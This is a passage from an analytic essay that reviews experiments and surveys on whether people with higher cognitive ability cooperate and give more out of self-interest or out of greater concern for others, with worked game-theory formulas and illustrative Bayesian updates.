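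Small differences in how often players lapse can have large effects because one betrayal may end cooperation for the rest of a match. Suppose each of two partners has a 1 per cent chance of lapsing in any round. Mutual cooperation then has a 92 per cent chance of lasting four more rounds. If each has a 5 per cent chance of lapsing, that falls to 66 per cent. The victims of a lapse may also trust their next partner less.

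The researchers put this idea into a formula. Let Δ be the value a player loses by making the worse choice, and let λ (lambda) measure how reliably she acts on such differences. The chance that she makes the worse choice is

1/(1 + e^(λΔ)).

If λ = 0, the player chooses each option half the time. As λ rises, she chooses the better option more often. For a defection after mutual cooperation, Δ is 16.75 points per round, which is the loss of 67 points spread over an average match of four rounds. With an illustrative λ of 0.1, she defects about 16 per cent of the time, and with λ = 0.3, less than 1 per cent of the time.

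In the formula, the player's goals determine Δ and her ability determines λ, a separation much like Bostrom's two axes. If she wanted to earn as little as possible, the better and worse choices would swap, and a higher λ would make her choose the lower-paying option more reliably. So if the formula describes people well, more able players will cooperate more in this game even if they care no more about their partners than other players do.

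### Where ability matters and where it doesn't

If lapses under temptation explain the difference, ability should matter less in games without temptation. Proto and his co-authors tested this with three more games at δ = 0.75.

In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt a stag get 48 each. A player who hunts a hare gets 25 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. When both are hunting a stag, neither can gain by switching to a hare, even for one round.

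In the battle of the sexes, two players must agree on one of two outcomes. One outcome gives the first player 48 points and the second 25, and the other reverses these payoffs. If the players don't agree, both get nothing. The fair solution is to take turns getting the larger payoff. A player who breaks this pattern loses points at once.

The researchers also designed a version with a compromise. Both players can accept 48 each, but if only one grabs more, she gets 52 and her partner gets 12. If both grab, they get 10 each. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a player can take a small gain now at the risk of a larger loss later.

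| Game | Immediate effect of breaking the cooperative pattern | Low scorers' points per round | High scorers' points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Gain 2 | 33.2 | 38.5 |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | Gain 4 | 32.9 | 37.5 |
| Stag hunt | Lose 23 | 44.5 | 45.2 |
| Battle of the sexes | Lose 25 or 48 | 23.1 | 23.9 |

High scorers earned about 5 points more per round in each game with a temptation and less than 1 point more in each game without one. Raven scores also predicted lapses in the two games with a temptation, but they did not significantly predict lapses in the stag hunt, and the evidence that they did in the battle of the sexes was weak.

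Ability made less difference in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, even though a lapse loses the player more in the stag hunt. The size of that loss therefore can't explain this pattern, and the formula needs a different λ for different games. Ability seems to matter more when a player must turn down a gain she can see to protect a larger one she has to imagine.

The low scorers also cooperated almost as well as the high scorers in the stag hunt, where cooperation was profitable and easy to sustain, so it is hard to claim that they were simply uncooperative.

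However, the four games separate the means reading from the values reading less well than they first appear to. Someone who cares about her partner has an extra reason to resist temptation, but she doesn't need it in a game where cooperating is already in her own interest. So if abler students were kinder, we would also expect the largest differences in the prisoner's dilemma and the compromise game.

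In the battle of the sexes, high scorers took turns more often, by over 10 percentage points, while low scorers were more likely to let the same player win twice running. This might support the values reading, since taking turns is fairer and didn't noticeably raise average earnings. But a player who keeps getting only 25 has a selfish reason to insist on taking turns. Taking turns is also harder to set up, because two people who can't talk have to agree on who goes first. Proto and colleagues explain the result by this difficulty, which seems at least as good an explanation as a greater love of fairness.

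### Agreeable students start well

We can learn more from when the difference appeared. If the more able students had arrived caring more about other people, they should have been somewhat more willing to cooperate from the start, because someone who cares about her partner needs less trust to take the risk.

Let w again be the weight a player puts on her partner's points, and let p be the chance that her partner will cooperate until betrayed. Otherwise the partner always defects. Compare following the cooperative rule herself with always defecting, over an average match at δ = 0.75. With a cooperative partner, the rule earns her 67 more points and her partner 105 more. With a constant defector, it loses her 13 and gives her partner 25. She should therefore cooperate if

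p(67 + 105w) ≥ (1 − p)(13 − 25w),

which rearranges to

p ≥ (13 − 25w)/(80 + 80w).

The threshold is still 16 per cent for a selfish player, but only about 7 per cent for a player with w = 0.25. So a kinder group should contain more people who open with cooperation, although the difference will be small if nearly everyone's initial trust is above 16 per cent.

The high and low scorers opened at similar rates, but agreeable students did not behave like everyone else. Agreeableness is a personality trait that covers altruism, trust and willingness to cooperate, and psychologists measure it by questionnaire. When the researchers sorted 114 other students by agreeableness instead of Raven score, the more agreeable group cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the very first round. The difference then shrank as the less agreeable students learned that cooperation paid. In the long run it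 was small. (One session, in which cooperation collapsed early, was so unusual that the researchers plotted it separately.)

A friendly disposition affected cooperation mainly at the start, while reasoning ability had little visible effect at first and a large one later. If ability worked by making people kinder, we might expect the two patterns to look more alike. Raven scores and agreeableness were also almost uncorrelated in the main treatment (−0.02).

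This is suggestive, but the early data are noisy. Across the 526 participants in all the prisoner's dilemma sessions, the estimated odds of cooperating in the first round were 4.5 times higher for the most agreeable student than for the least agreeable, and 2.6 times higher for the student with the highest Raven score than for the one with the lowest. Only the agreeableness estimate was statistically significant, but the two estimates are too uncertain to show that ability mattered less than agreeableness. Ability may have had a modest early effect that the study couldn't detect.

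A third sorting, by conscientiousness, gives another reason not to treat cooperation in this game as a measure of good character. Among 122 students, the less conscientious group cooperated more, although one might expect orderly, dutiful people to be reliable partners. The researchers attribute this to caution, which is part of the questionnaire's definition of conscientiousness. Cautious players didn't want to risk being the only one to cooperate.

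Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2018) present the three sortings as tests of three explanations in *Why societies cooperate*, a summary for general readers: a good heart, good norms and "insightful self-interest". They find "overwhelming support" for intelligence as the main condition for a cooperative society, which goes well beyond what a few simple games among students can establish. Still, they produced the most careful evidence that abler people cooperate more, and they explain it by self-interest. Anyone who cites that evidence for the values reading has to disagree with them about what it means.

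### What the study takes for granted

Proto and colleagues assume from the start that players have the same aim whatever their intelligence, which limits how far this experiment can support the means reading. They take that aim to be a simple outcome that is as profitable as possible for both players and leaves their earnings nearly equal. Abler players then differ only in that they can think of more strategies, pick better ones, and carry out their chosen strategy more consistently.

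The study assumes a version of the means reading and shows that it fits the data well. This result is informative because the fit could have been poor. But the researchers didn't estimate a model in which abler players also had kinder aims, so the study doesn't show that such a model would fit worse. The aim they assume isn't purely selfish, because it includes a dislike of unequal earnings even when the player is ahead.

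After some of the sessions, the researchers asked participants directly whether they had cooperated because it felt like the right thing to do or because it made them feel nice. High and low scorers gave similar answers. This counts a little against the idea, which Mill's account of money and virtue suggests, that successful cooperators come to value cooperation for its own sake. If that had happened during the session, high scorers should have been more likely to report it. But people are not always good judges of their own motives, and an hour in a laboratory is probably too short for such a change.

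Response times are consistent with both interpretations. Once the high scorers had settled into cooperation, they chose it about two seconds faster than defection in the 2015 version, while the low scorers showed no such difference. Cooperation had apparently become the high scorers' default, which may be the beginning of a value or just a way to avoid repeating the same calculation.

### How far the finding should move anyone

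The earlier example with chances of 95 and 90 per cent used Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities on evidence. The same rule can incorporate this study's other results. The probabilities below are again illustrative.

Suppose the chance that abler students would cooperate more at δ = 0.75 was 0.8 on the means reading and 0.9 on the values reading. The means reading gets the lower figure because selfish students, however able, might have failed to trust one another. Someone who began by thinking the readings equally likely should now give the values reading

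(0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

If she had started at 20 per cent, she would now be at 22. The finding is large and statistically solid, but it does little to help choose between the two readings.

Repeating the experiment with more participants would make us surer that abler students cooperate more, but not much surer why. The repetitions aren't independent on either reading, because once we know that selfish students manage to cooperate in this game, or that kind ones do, the next success is close to what we already expected. Ten successes would therefore shift the odds by much less than multiplying them by 9/8 ten times, which would more than triple them.

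The groups' similar start is more informative. Suppose it had a probability of 0.7 on the means reading and 0.35 on a values reading in which abler students arrive with more concern for others. The odds of the values reading then halve, and the person who had reached 53 per cent drops to 36. Someone who thinks that concern grows through successful cooperation would also expect the groups to start out similar, so this shouldn't change her estimate.

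To separate the readings properly, we need a case in which they predict different behaviour. One way is to keep the sorting by ability but make cooperation less profitable, as Proto and colleagues did in a treatment with δ = 0.5. The cleanest test would make defection the more profitable choice. If abler players cooperate only when it is profitable, they should then defect at least as much as anyone else. Suppose the chance that abler players still cooperate more than others, at a cost to themselves, is 0.1 on the means reading and 0.6 on the values reading. Seeing them do so would multiply the odds on the values reading by six, raising its probability from 53 to 87 per cent. Seeing them stop would lower it only to about 33 per cent, because even people who care about others may defect when they expect their partners to.

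That last complication disappears if the other person has no move to make. For example, a student might be given money that she can privately share with a stranger who can never reward or punish her. She has no partner to mistrust and no future earnings to protect, so skill at the game can't explain what she gives away. If more able people reliably gave more in that setting, the result would be hard to explain under the means reading.

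## What able players do when cooperation stops paying

Proto and colleagues also ran their experiment with the continuation probability δ lowered from 0.75 to 0.5, which shortened the average match from four rounds to two but left the payoffs unchanged. If abler students cooperate because they care more about their partners, much of their lead in cooperation should survive this change. The lead should shrink or vanish if they cooperate to earn money, because shorter matches make cooperation a riskier way to earn it.

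Cooperation could still last at δ = 0.5 between two players who expected it from each other. But a player who doesn't know whether her partner will cooperate can expect to gain from cooperating only if she puts the chance that he will above 38 per cent, compared with 16 per cent at δ = 0.75. Cooperating with a defector loses her 13 points in both treatments, because the whole loss comes in the first round, but cooperating with a cooperative partner gains her only 21 points at δ = 0.5, compared with 67 at δ = 0.75.

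### Sixty students, then 110

In the 2015 version of the study, 30 high scorers and 30 low scorers played at δ = 0.5, with two sessions for each group. In one of each group's sessions, the researchers gave every student a slip of paper with her own Raven score and a summary of the scores in the room. They gave students no information about scores in the other session.

No group came close to full cooperation. It declined in both groups, apparently faster among the high scorers.

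| Share of choices that were cooperative | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Students knew their scores | 29.9% | 16.9% |
| Students did not know (first 20 rounds) | 16.3% | 11.9% |

The low scorers cooperated more in both comparisons, though the difference was statistically significant only where students knew their scores. Proto and colleagues report "no difference" between the groups in their abstract. That is fair if they mean that neither group learned to cooperate, but it doesn't match the averages.

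Those averages are weak evidence, however. Each row compares one session with another, and a few early betrayals can lower cooperation throughout a session. One of the four sessions also ended early, after a student called out "Let's cooperate!" in round 24.

Low scorers cooperated more partly because of how they treated defectors. In the sessions where students knew their scores, both groups responded similarly to a partner who had just cooperated. But for most of the session, low scorers were more likely to keep cooperating with a partner who had just defected. The researchers suggest that low scorers took longer to predict how others would react, though kindness is another possible explanation. On the researchers' account, low scorers stopped forgiving defectors once they learned that it didn't bring cooperation back.

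The December 2017 version expands the same treatment to eight sessions with 110 students. With more data, the low scorers' lead disappeared. Cooperation fell from about 50 per cent to very low levels in every low-scoring session. It fell or stayed roughly flat in three of the four high-scoring sessions and rose in the fourth, which Proto and colleagues treat as an anomaly. Apart from that session, they find that cooperation was low and similar in the two groups.

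The odd session still fits the theory quite well, because cooperation at δ = 0.5 should be able to take hold if enough people in a room trust one another. So the treatment shows that the very large lead abler students had at δ = 0.75 mostly disappeared, not that they defect more than others.

It is also unclear how telling students their scores affects cooperation. Both groups cooperated more in the 2015 sessions where they knew their scores, but Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that disclosure hampers cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

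### Defecting was no longer a mistake

When the researchers compared the groups after similar amounts of practice at δ = 0.75, low scorers who always defected earned 6.8 points a round less than they could have earned by cooperating and punishing defection. The same comparison at δ = 0.5 looks very different:

| Strategy at δ = 0.5 | High scorers: share using it | High scorers: points per round | Low scorers: share using it | Low scorers: points per round |
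|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, but punish defection | 30% | 29.8 | 23% | 26.2 |
| Always cooperate | 8% | 25.8 | 4% | 21.5 |
| Always defect | 62% | 30.8 | 74% | 28.7 |

Always defecting now earned the most in both groups, because too few partners rewarded cooperation and punished defection for a selfish player to gain by doing the same. Most students in both groups therefore did what a well-informed selfish player would have done.

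A slightly unselfish player might have acted differently. Suppose a high scorer who always defects switches to cooperating until betrayed. Against this mixture of partners, she loses about 2 points over an average match and her partner gains about 39, so she should switch if w, the weight she puts on her partner's points, is above 2/39, or about 0.05. A low scorer would lose about 5 points and her partner would gain about 34, so she should switch if w is above about 0.14.

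High scorers thus needed less concern for others to make cooperation worthwhile, yet 62 per cent of them always defected. We can't conclude that most of them cared very little about their partners, because they didn't know the mixture of strategies in the room. A student who thought that only one partner in ten was cooperative and the rest always defected would have needed a w of about 0.34 to make cooperation worthwhile.

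This evidence still counts somewhat against the values reading. In a clean test, seeing abler players stop cooperating would lower its probability from 53 to about 33 per cent, using the illustrative figures. The drop should be smaller here because a kind but wary student might also have defected, and one able group did learn to cooperate.

### Playing only once

A one-shot game is a cleaner test because a selfish player should defect whatever she expects her partner to do. The same is true in the last round of a match of known length, which makes that round useful for testing AI models too. *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Kanazawa and Fontaine, 2013) reports a one-shot test with 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics. Paired players sat in separate rooms and never met. A lone defector got 5, mutual cooperators got 3 each, mutual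 defectors got 1 each, and a lone cooperator got nothing. After choosing, each player took a pattern test similar to the Raven test.

Among people who scored at or below the median, 53 per cent cooperated, compared with 37 per cent of those above it. The researchers estimate that 15 extra IQ points roughly halve the odds of cooperating, which would lower an even chance to about 34 per cent. This estimate is very imprecise, as the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from multiplying the odds by 0.28 to multiplying them by 0.96, and the latter would be hardly any effect. The researchers also had to use norms from a different test to convert scores into IQ points.

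Some participants made their choice in front of a blank screen. The others made theirs in front of a video of a young man playing the same game, who occasionally looked up into the camera. The video didn't make anyone's choice less anonymous, but cooperation was 56 per cent with it and 35 per cent without it.

| Share who cooperated | Blank screen | Video of another player |
|---|---|---|
| At or below the median score | 37% | 68% |
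| Above the median score | 33% | 40% |

Kanazawa and Fontaine give the rates of 68 and 33 per cent, and the other two can be calculated from their totals. With a blank screen, one person choosing differently would have changed either group's rate by more than the gap between them. Most of the overall gap came from lower scorers who were watching the video. Splitting people at the median is crude, so exact scores may still have been linked to choices in front of the blank screen, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

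The researchers offer an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors hardly ever dealt with anyone anonymously, and anything that looked like a real person was one, so the human brain struggles with anonymous games and video images. They also argue that more intelligent people are better at recognising what is unusual about these situations. On this account, the lower scorers cooperated because they acted as if they were in an ordinary social situation, where other people find out what you did, and not because they were especially kind. That reading of the lower scorers could be right even without the evolutionary explanation, since most people today also spend their lives among others they will meet again.

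### How much concern a choice reveals

In a one-shot game with the Warwick payoffs, a player cooperates only if she puts enough weight, w, on her partner's payoff relative to her own. She needs a w of about 0.06 if she is sure that her partner will cooperate, and 0.52 if she is sure that he will defect. Most players are sure of neither, so the weight they need is between these two values.

Let p be the chance she gives to her partner cooperating. If he cooperates, her own cooperation costs her 2 points and gives him 36. If he defects, it costs her 13 and gives him 25. So she should cooperate when

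p(36w − 2) + (1 − p)(25w − 13) ≥ 0,

which rearranges to

w ≥ (13 − 11p)/(25 + 11p).

With the LSE payoffs, cooperating costs her 2 and gives him 3 if he cooperates, and costs her 1 and gives him 4 if he defects. The condition becomes

w ≥ (1 + p)/(4 − p).

| Chance she gives to her partner cooperating | Concern needed, Warwick payoffs | Concern needed, LSE payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.52 | 0.25 |
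| 50% | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 0.06 | 0.67 |

Cooperation can therefore show slight or great concern for the other player, depending on the payoffs and on what the player expects. In the LSE game, a player who thinks the other is as likely to cooperate as not must value a stranger's winnings at more than two-fifths of their own to cooperate. About 46 per cent of participants cooperated. Perhaps they did care that much about someone they would never meet, but it seems worth looking for other explanations.

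Kanazawa and Fontaine cite earlier work suggesting that more intelligent people have more altruistic preferences, and say that such people defect more despite this. The threshold shows how both could be true. If w were 0.2 for abler students and 0.1 for the rest, both groups would be below the threshold and would defect in this game unless they made a mistake. So even a solid finding that abler people defect more in one-shot games wouldn't show that they care less about others.

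Trust has opposite effects in the two columns. A player at the LSE with a fixed w of 0.4 should cooperate with a partner she expects to defect, and defect against one she expects to cooperate. Few people seem to behave like this. In an experiment by Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), which Kanazawa and Fontaine cite, half of the participants cooperated on condition that others did, and 30 per cent never cooperated. For the conditional cooperators, w apparently rises when a partner is kind and falls when he isn't. We can learn about their values by seeing what they do once they know how a partner has treated them.

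### Truck drivers with nothing to gain

*Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment* (Burks, Carpenter and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment with 1,066 trainee truck drivers at an American company, which Jones uses to argue that abler people are nicer. Two players each started with $5. The first could send all of it or none, and the second could then return anything from $0 to $5 of his own. The experimenters doubled whatever either player sent. Every trainee chose in both roles, and as second player he stated separately what he would return if he received money and if he received nothing.

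As first players, 67 per cent of the trainees sent their $5. A trainee at the top of the IQ range was an estimated 28 percentage points more likely to send it than one at the bottom, after adjustment for age, income, personality and other differences. But sending was also profitable on average, because second players who had received money returned $3.73, which became $7.46 after doubling. More able trainees were better at predicting what others would do and more willing to take a favourable risk. Adjusting for attitudes to risk and expected returns as well reduced the gap to 21 points, which was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

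The second player doesn't have to guess what his partner will do. Each dollar he returns costs him a dollar and gives his partner two. If he gives his partner's money a fixed weight w relative to his own, he should return all $5 when w is above 0.5 and nothing when it is below, whether or not his partner sent anything.

How much trainees returned depended on whether their partner had sent them money, and more so among the abler trainees. The correlation between IQ and the amount returned was 0.09 when the partner had sent $5 and −0.17 when he had sent nothing. Both are weak, with IQ accounting for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the first case and about 3 per cent in the second. The negative correlation is evidence against the idea that intelligence simply makes people more concerned for others, since both correlations should then be positive. Burks and colleagues conclude that higher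 ability doesn't produce "blind selfishness" either, which seems right.

Someone who favours the values reading could reply that fairness is a moral aim too, and that the abler trainees were more strongly committed to it. But the same pattern could appear if all the trainees had the same aim and the abler ones made fewer mistakes. Suppose everyone means to return $4 to a partner who sent money and $0.50 to one who didn't, but some people choose at random and return $2.50 on average:

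| Share choosing at random | Average return after $5 | Average return after nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.85 | $0.70 |
| 30% | $3.55 | $1.10 |

The group that makes fewer mistakes returns more to generous partners and less to ungenerous ones, just as the abler trainees did.

Burks and colleagues argue, about preferences in general, that mistakes alone should make less able people's choices more scattered without shifting their average. That holds if people are equally likely to err in either direction, but a trainee who means to return nothing can only err by returning too much. The less able trainees did seem to make more mistakes. For example, their choices between lotteries and fixed payments contradicted one another more often.

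The means reading can therefore explain how the second players behaved, if the trainees' shared aim includes repaying kindness. This doesn't prove that the more able trainees had the same values as the rest, because Burks and colleagues didn't estimate how much of the pattern came from mistakes.

### Games with a common pot

Experiments in which several people contribute to a common pot give mixed results. Kanazawa and Fontaine describe one by Millet and Dewitte (2007), in which four players had to reach a threshold for the pot to pay out. Players who gave more than their share were significantly more intelligent than those who gave their share or less. But those who gave exactly their share scored slightly lower than those who gave less, so generosity didn't rise steadily with intelligence.

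Before choosing, the participants had also watched the group miss the threshold twice, with 95 and 98 per cent of what it needed, so giving a little extra may have looked like a sensible way to avoid a third failure. Millet and Dewitte suggest that generosity advertises intelligence, because abler people can more easily earn back what they give away. If so, generosity can serve the giver's own interests.

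Han and colleagues (2012), whom Kanazawa and Fontaine also cite, found that more intelligent Chinese children were no more altruistic than their classmates in a common-pot game or in a standard ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. They were more generous only in a complex version of the ultimatum game in which the players swapped roles. A child who will soon receive offers has a selfish reason to make generous ones, and a more intelligent child may see this sooner.

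### Confusion, reputation and habit

All of these experiments use behaviour to infer what people care about, and at least three other things can produce the same behaviour.

The simplest explanation is confusion. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only mistake a selfish player can make is to cooperate. In a repeated game with δ = 0.75 and a trustworthy partner, her mistake is to defect. A selfish player who makes fewer mistakes will therefore look kinder in the repeated game and meaner in the one-shot game.

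In the formula that Proto and colleagues use for lapses, λ measures how reliably a player acts on differences in payoff. At the LSE, a selfish player who thinks her partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect earns 1.5 points more by defecting. She cooperates by mistake 46 per cent of the time if λ is 0.1, and 32 per cent of the time if λ is 0.5. At δ = 0.75, however, raising λ makes her cooperate more. So the formula can produce both the Warwick result and the LSE result without any change in what players want.

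Confusion is hard to spot from overall rates of cooperation. According to a 1995 survey by Sally that Kanazawa and Fontaine cite, roughly half of players cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, about the same as if everyone flipped a coin. Researchers could test for confusion by having people play against a computer that gains nothing from the points it wins, since anyone who cooperates with it isn't doing so out of concern for a partner.

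Concern for reputation can also look like kindness, even when nobody is watching. Besides the video at the LSE, Kanazawa and Fontaine cite an experiment by Haley and Fessler (2005) in which people gave away more money when the computer's wallpaper showed a stylised pair of eyes. They also cite one by Burnham and Hare (2007) in which people contributed more to a common pot in front of a robot with human-like eyes. The eyes did not make people's choices any less anonymous, so concern for the recipients doesn't easily explain the extra generosity.

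The truck drivers had a more realistic reason to think about reputation. They played in groups of 20 to 30 at their new employer's training school. The experimenters paired them anonymously, but a trainee might still have wondered who would eventually see his choices. Trainees with higher ability may have been more alert to this. Burks and colleagues propose that such people see the social consequences of their actions more clearly, including the effects on their reputation.

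Habit is the hardest of the three to separate from a change in values. Someone who repays favours all week may repay one in a laboratory without thinking. If abler people find profitable cooperation sooner, they may also acquire the habit sooner, which would make them look kinder in a one-shot game. Proto and colleagues found that at δ = 0.75, high scorers eventually took less time to choose cooperation than defection, as if cooperating had become automatic. They found no such difference at δ = 0.5, where cooperation rarely succeeded.

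But the students at δ = 0.5 were different people who had never spent an hour cooperating profitably in that laboratory, so their behaviour doesn't show whether someone who has learned to cooperate for money will keep cooperating when it no longer pays. Researchers could test this by letting high scorers settle into cooperation at δ = 0.75 and then having each play once with a stranger, for gradually larger stakes and with plenty of time to think. Students who cooperated out of habit should do so less as defecting becomes more tempting and they think it over, whereas those who had come to care about their partners should still be willing to give up some money for a stranger.

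## Whether ability changes what people value

In an anonymous dictator game, one person gets some money and decides how much to give to a stranger who can't respond, so neither distrust nor hope of repayment should affect the choice. If ability makes people care more about others, abler people should give more. If it only makes them better at getting what they already want, they should give about as much as everyone else, or slightly less if some of the others give by mistake.

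The evidence is mixed. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) lists nine laboratory studies of ability and generosity. Abler people were less generous in four of them, more generous in three, and about the same in two. In two of the nine, the one-shot prisoner's dilemma at the London School of Economics and Millet and Dewitte's common-pot game, a player's choice depends on what she expects of others. Without those two, abler people were less generous in three studies, more generous in two, and about the same in two. Counting studies ignores how large and careful each one was, but abler people clearly don't reliably give more.

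One of the studies with a negative link is *Social Preferences and Cognitive Reflection* (2015), in which Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara used a test whose questions have tempting wrong answers. (If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.) Each dictator made 24 choices. In some, giving to the recipient cost the dictator money, while in others the dictator got the same amount whatever she chose. Having both kinds is useful because someone with only a slight concern for strangers will help when it's free and keep the money when it isn't, and the standard game can't distinguish her from someone who doesn't care at all.

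The negative results may overstate how selfish abler people are, because mistakes can look like kindness here, as in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. How people behave with small sums in a laboratory may also be a poor guide to what they do with their own money, which is a good reason to look at behaviour outside the laboratory.

### Gifts, votes and cars in Sweden

Swedish men born between 1951 and 1979 had to enlist for military service at 18 or 19, when they took a test of logical, verbal, spatial and technical ability. High scorers got more attractive postings, so the men had a reason to try hard. Elinder and Erixson matched the scores of more than 1.2 million men to official records of three things the men did later in life.

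| Behaviour | What counted | Increase per standard deviation of ability, all men | The same, comparing twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | At least one gift of 200 kronor (about $20) to a major charity, 2012–2015 | 41% | 26% |
| Voting | Voting in the 2009 European Parliament election | 30% | 11% |
| Eco-friendly car | A car in the household that ran on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity, 2007–2015 | 14% | 13% |

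A standard deviation is about 15 IQ points. The percentages are relative, so the 41 per cent for charity is a rise of 7.1 percentage points from a base of about 17 per cent. Men with the top score were more than five times as likely to have given to charity as men with the lowest. Among roughly 3,000 women who had volunteered for service, those with higher scores also gave and voted more, but the link with cars was too weak to distinguish from zero.

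These records are much better evidence of generosity than people's own accounts. Charities reported the gifts to the tax authorities, so donors didn't need to be good at filling in forms to show up in the data. Donors could get a tax reduction if they gave at least 2,000 kronor in a year, but gifts didn't cluster at that amount, so the reduction doesn't seem to have been the main motive.

The acts are less clear evidence of anyone's final goals. Elinder and Erixson concede that these behaviours may not be mainly prosocial. A man may vote because he enjoys following politics, or buy an ethanol car because he likes the car.

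Abler men may also have had parents who taught them to be generous. To account for this, the researchers compared 5,890 pairs of twin brothers to see whether the higher-scoring twin gave more, and adjusted for a personality rating from enlistment. Among the twins, the link with giving fell from 7.6 percentage points to 4.7, and the link with voting from 12.9 to 4.8. The factors these adjustments removed therefore account for about 38 per cent of the first link and 63 per cent of the second. The remaining links are substantial, though the one for cars is barely significant.

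In the blog post *Smarter People Are More Prosocial*, Stewart-Williams says the twin comparison strengthens the case that intelligence directly increases prosocial behaviour. It does, but it isn't conclusive, because Elinder and Erixson identified twins by their parents and quarter of birth. The pairs therefore include fraternal twins, who differ genetically as much as ordinary brothers do, and some of those differences could affect both test scores and generosity. Even if intelligence does cause the giving, it might do so without changing what people want.

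### What people say they value

Elinder and Erixson matched the test scores of 581 men to a survey in which the men rated their own altruism. On average, men who scored one standard deviation higher rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic. This link is slight. If both measures follow a bell curve, a man one standard deviation above average in ability has about a 56 per cent chance of rating himself more altruistic than average. Because of the survey's privacy terms, the researchers could not check whether the men who called themselves altruistic were the ones who gave to charity.

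Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, report a far larger survey, of 80,000 people in 76 countries. They asked how willing people were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return, and how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros. They chose these questions because the answers had predicted people's real choices in experiments. Their only measure of ability was how far people agreed, on an 11-point scale, that they were good at maths.

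Each extra point on the maths scale went with 0.044 standard deviations more altruism, but also with 0.040 more willingness to take revenge and punish unfairness. Someone at the top of the scale would be about 0.44 standard deviations more altruistic than someone at the bottom, and 0.40 more willing to retaliate. Similarly, among the truck drivers, more able trainees returned more to partners who had trusted them and less to those who hadn't. Neither pattern seems to be simply a matter of caring more about other people.

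Some of the pattern may come from how people use rating scales. A person who tends to choose high numbers will appear good at maths, generous and vengeful. The link with maths was strongest for trust, which the survey measured only by a self-rating, and weakest for patience, which it measured mostly by choices between sums of money. But rating habits can't explain the whole pattern, because in the Swedish survey ability predicted altruism slightly better when it was measured by the enlistment test (0.15) than by self-rated maths (0.11).

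By contrast, Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates found that adults in Britain who scored higher on reasoning tests endorsed moral values less strongly, according to Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*. They asked about six values: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. In the first study, 463 people answered these questions and took verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning tests about two weeks later. In the second, which was preregistered, 857 people did everything in one session. The links were modest, but both studies found them for all six values, including care.

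This is a problem for the values reading, which requires concern for others to rise with ability. But people who find a questionnaire difficult may be quicker to agree with any statement in it. Abler people would then score lower on every value even if they cared just as much.

Jeromy Anglim and Andrew Marty, however, got a more favourable result from 15,522 Australians, as described by Hedrih (2024), in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*. Abler people put more weight on benevolence, meaning helping others, and on universalism, which covers understanding and tolerance. They put less weight on security, tradition and conformity. All of the links were weak. The ones with benevolence and universalism came entirely from crystallised intelligence, which is knowledge and skill that people have picked up, and not from fluid intelligence, which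 is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If reasoning power itself made people kinder, fluid intelligence should have mattered too. (In Sweden, the logical and verbal subtests predicted all three behaviours best, so the studies disagree about this as well.)

The British and Australian findings could both be right if abler people hold moral values less strongly but give kindness more weight relative to the others. Suppose an average person rates care at 4.0 and loyalty at 3.8, while an abler person rates them at 3.8 and 3.2. The abler person rates both lower but puts care further ahead of loyalty.

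Some studies find almost no relationship between intelligence and generosity. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes online tools for better reasoning, found that IQ had a correlation of 0.01 with how much money people said they gave to charity and −0.06 with how much time they said they volunteered.

### Why an abler person might give more

It helps to write down what has to be true for someone to make a gift. Let w be the weight she puts on the recipient's benefit relative to her own, as before. Let b be how much good she thinks the gift will do, c what the money is worth to her if she keeps it, and r whatever she gets out of giving, such as a better reputation. She gives when

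wb + r > c.

Take a gift of 200 kronor, and suppose that c = 200, r = 0, w = 0.08 and she thinks the gift would do 2,000 kronor's worth of good. Then wb is 160, and she keeps the money. Any of these changes would lead her to give:

| What changes | New value | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has more money to spare | c = 150 | 160 | 150 |
| Giving improves her standing | r = 50 | 210 | 200 |
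| She learns that the charity does more good | b = 3,000 | 240 | 200 |
| She cares more about the recipient | w = 0.11 | 220 | 200 |

The tax authorities would receive the same record in all four cases, but only the last is a change in her final goals.

The easiest explanation to test is that abler people earn more, so a gift is less of a sacrifice for them. But when Elinder and Erixson adjusted the twin comparison for income, education, marriage and children together, the estimates hardly changed. A variant is that abler people give more because they can more easily earn the money back. That probably doesn't explain much here either, because the men were on average in their late forties or early fifties, so their incomes should already have largely reflected their earning power.

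The same adjustment counts against the idea that abler people give more because they spend longer in education and learn to give there. But it used only years of education, so it would miss any difference in how much people learned in those years.

Abler people may learn the norms around them more quickly. Elinder and Erixson chose their three behaviours partly because society generally encourages them, which makes sense for a study of prosocial behaviour. Abler men were more likely to do each of the three, but quick learners of Swedish norms would be too, whether or not they cared more about others. A society that encouraged something harmful would be a better test, because quick learners there should do more harm and people with greater concern for others should do less.

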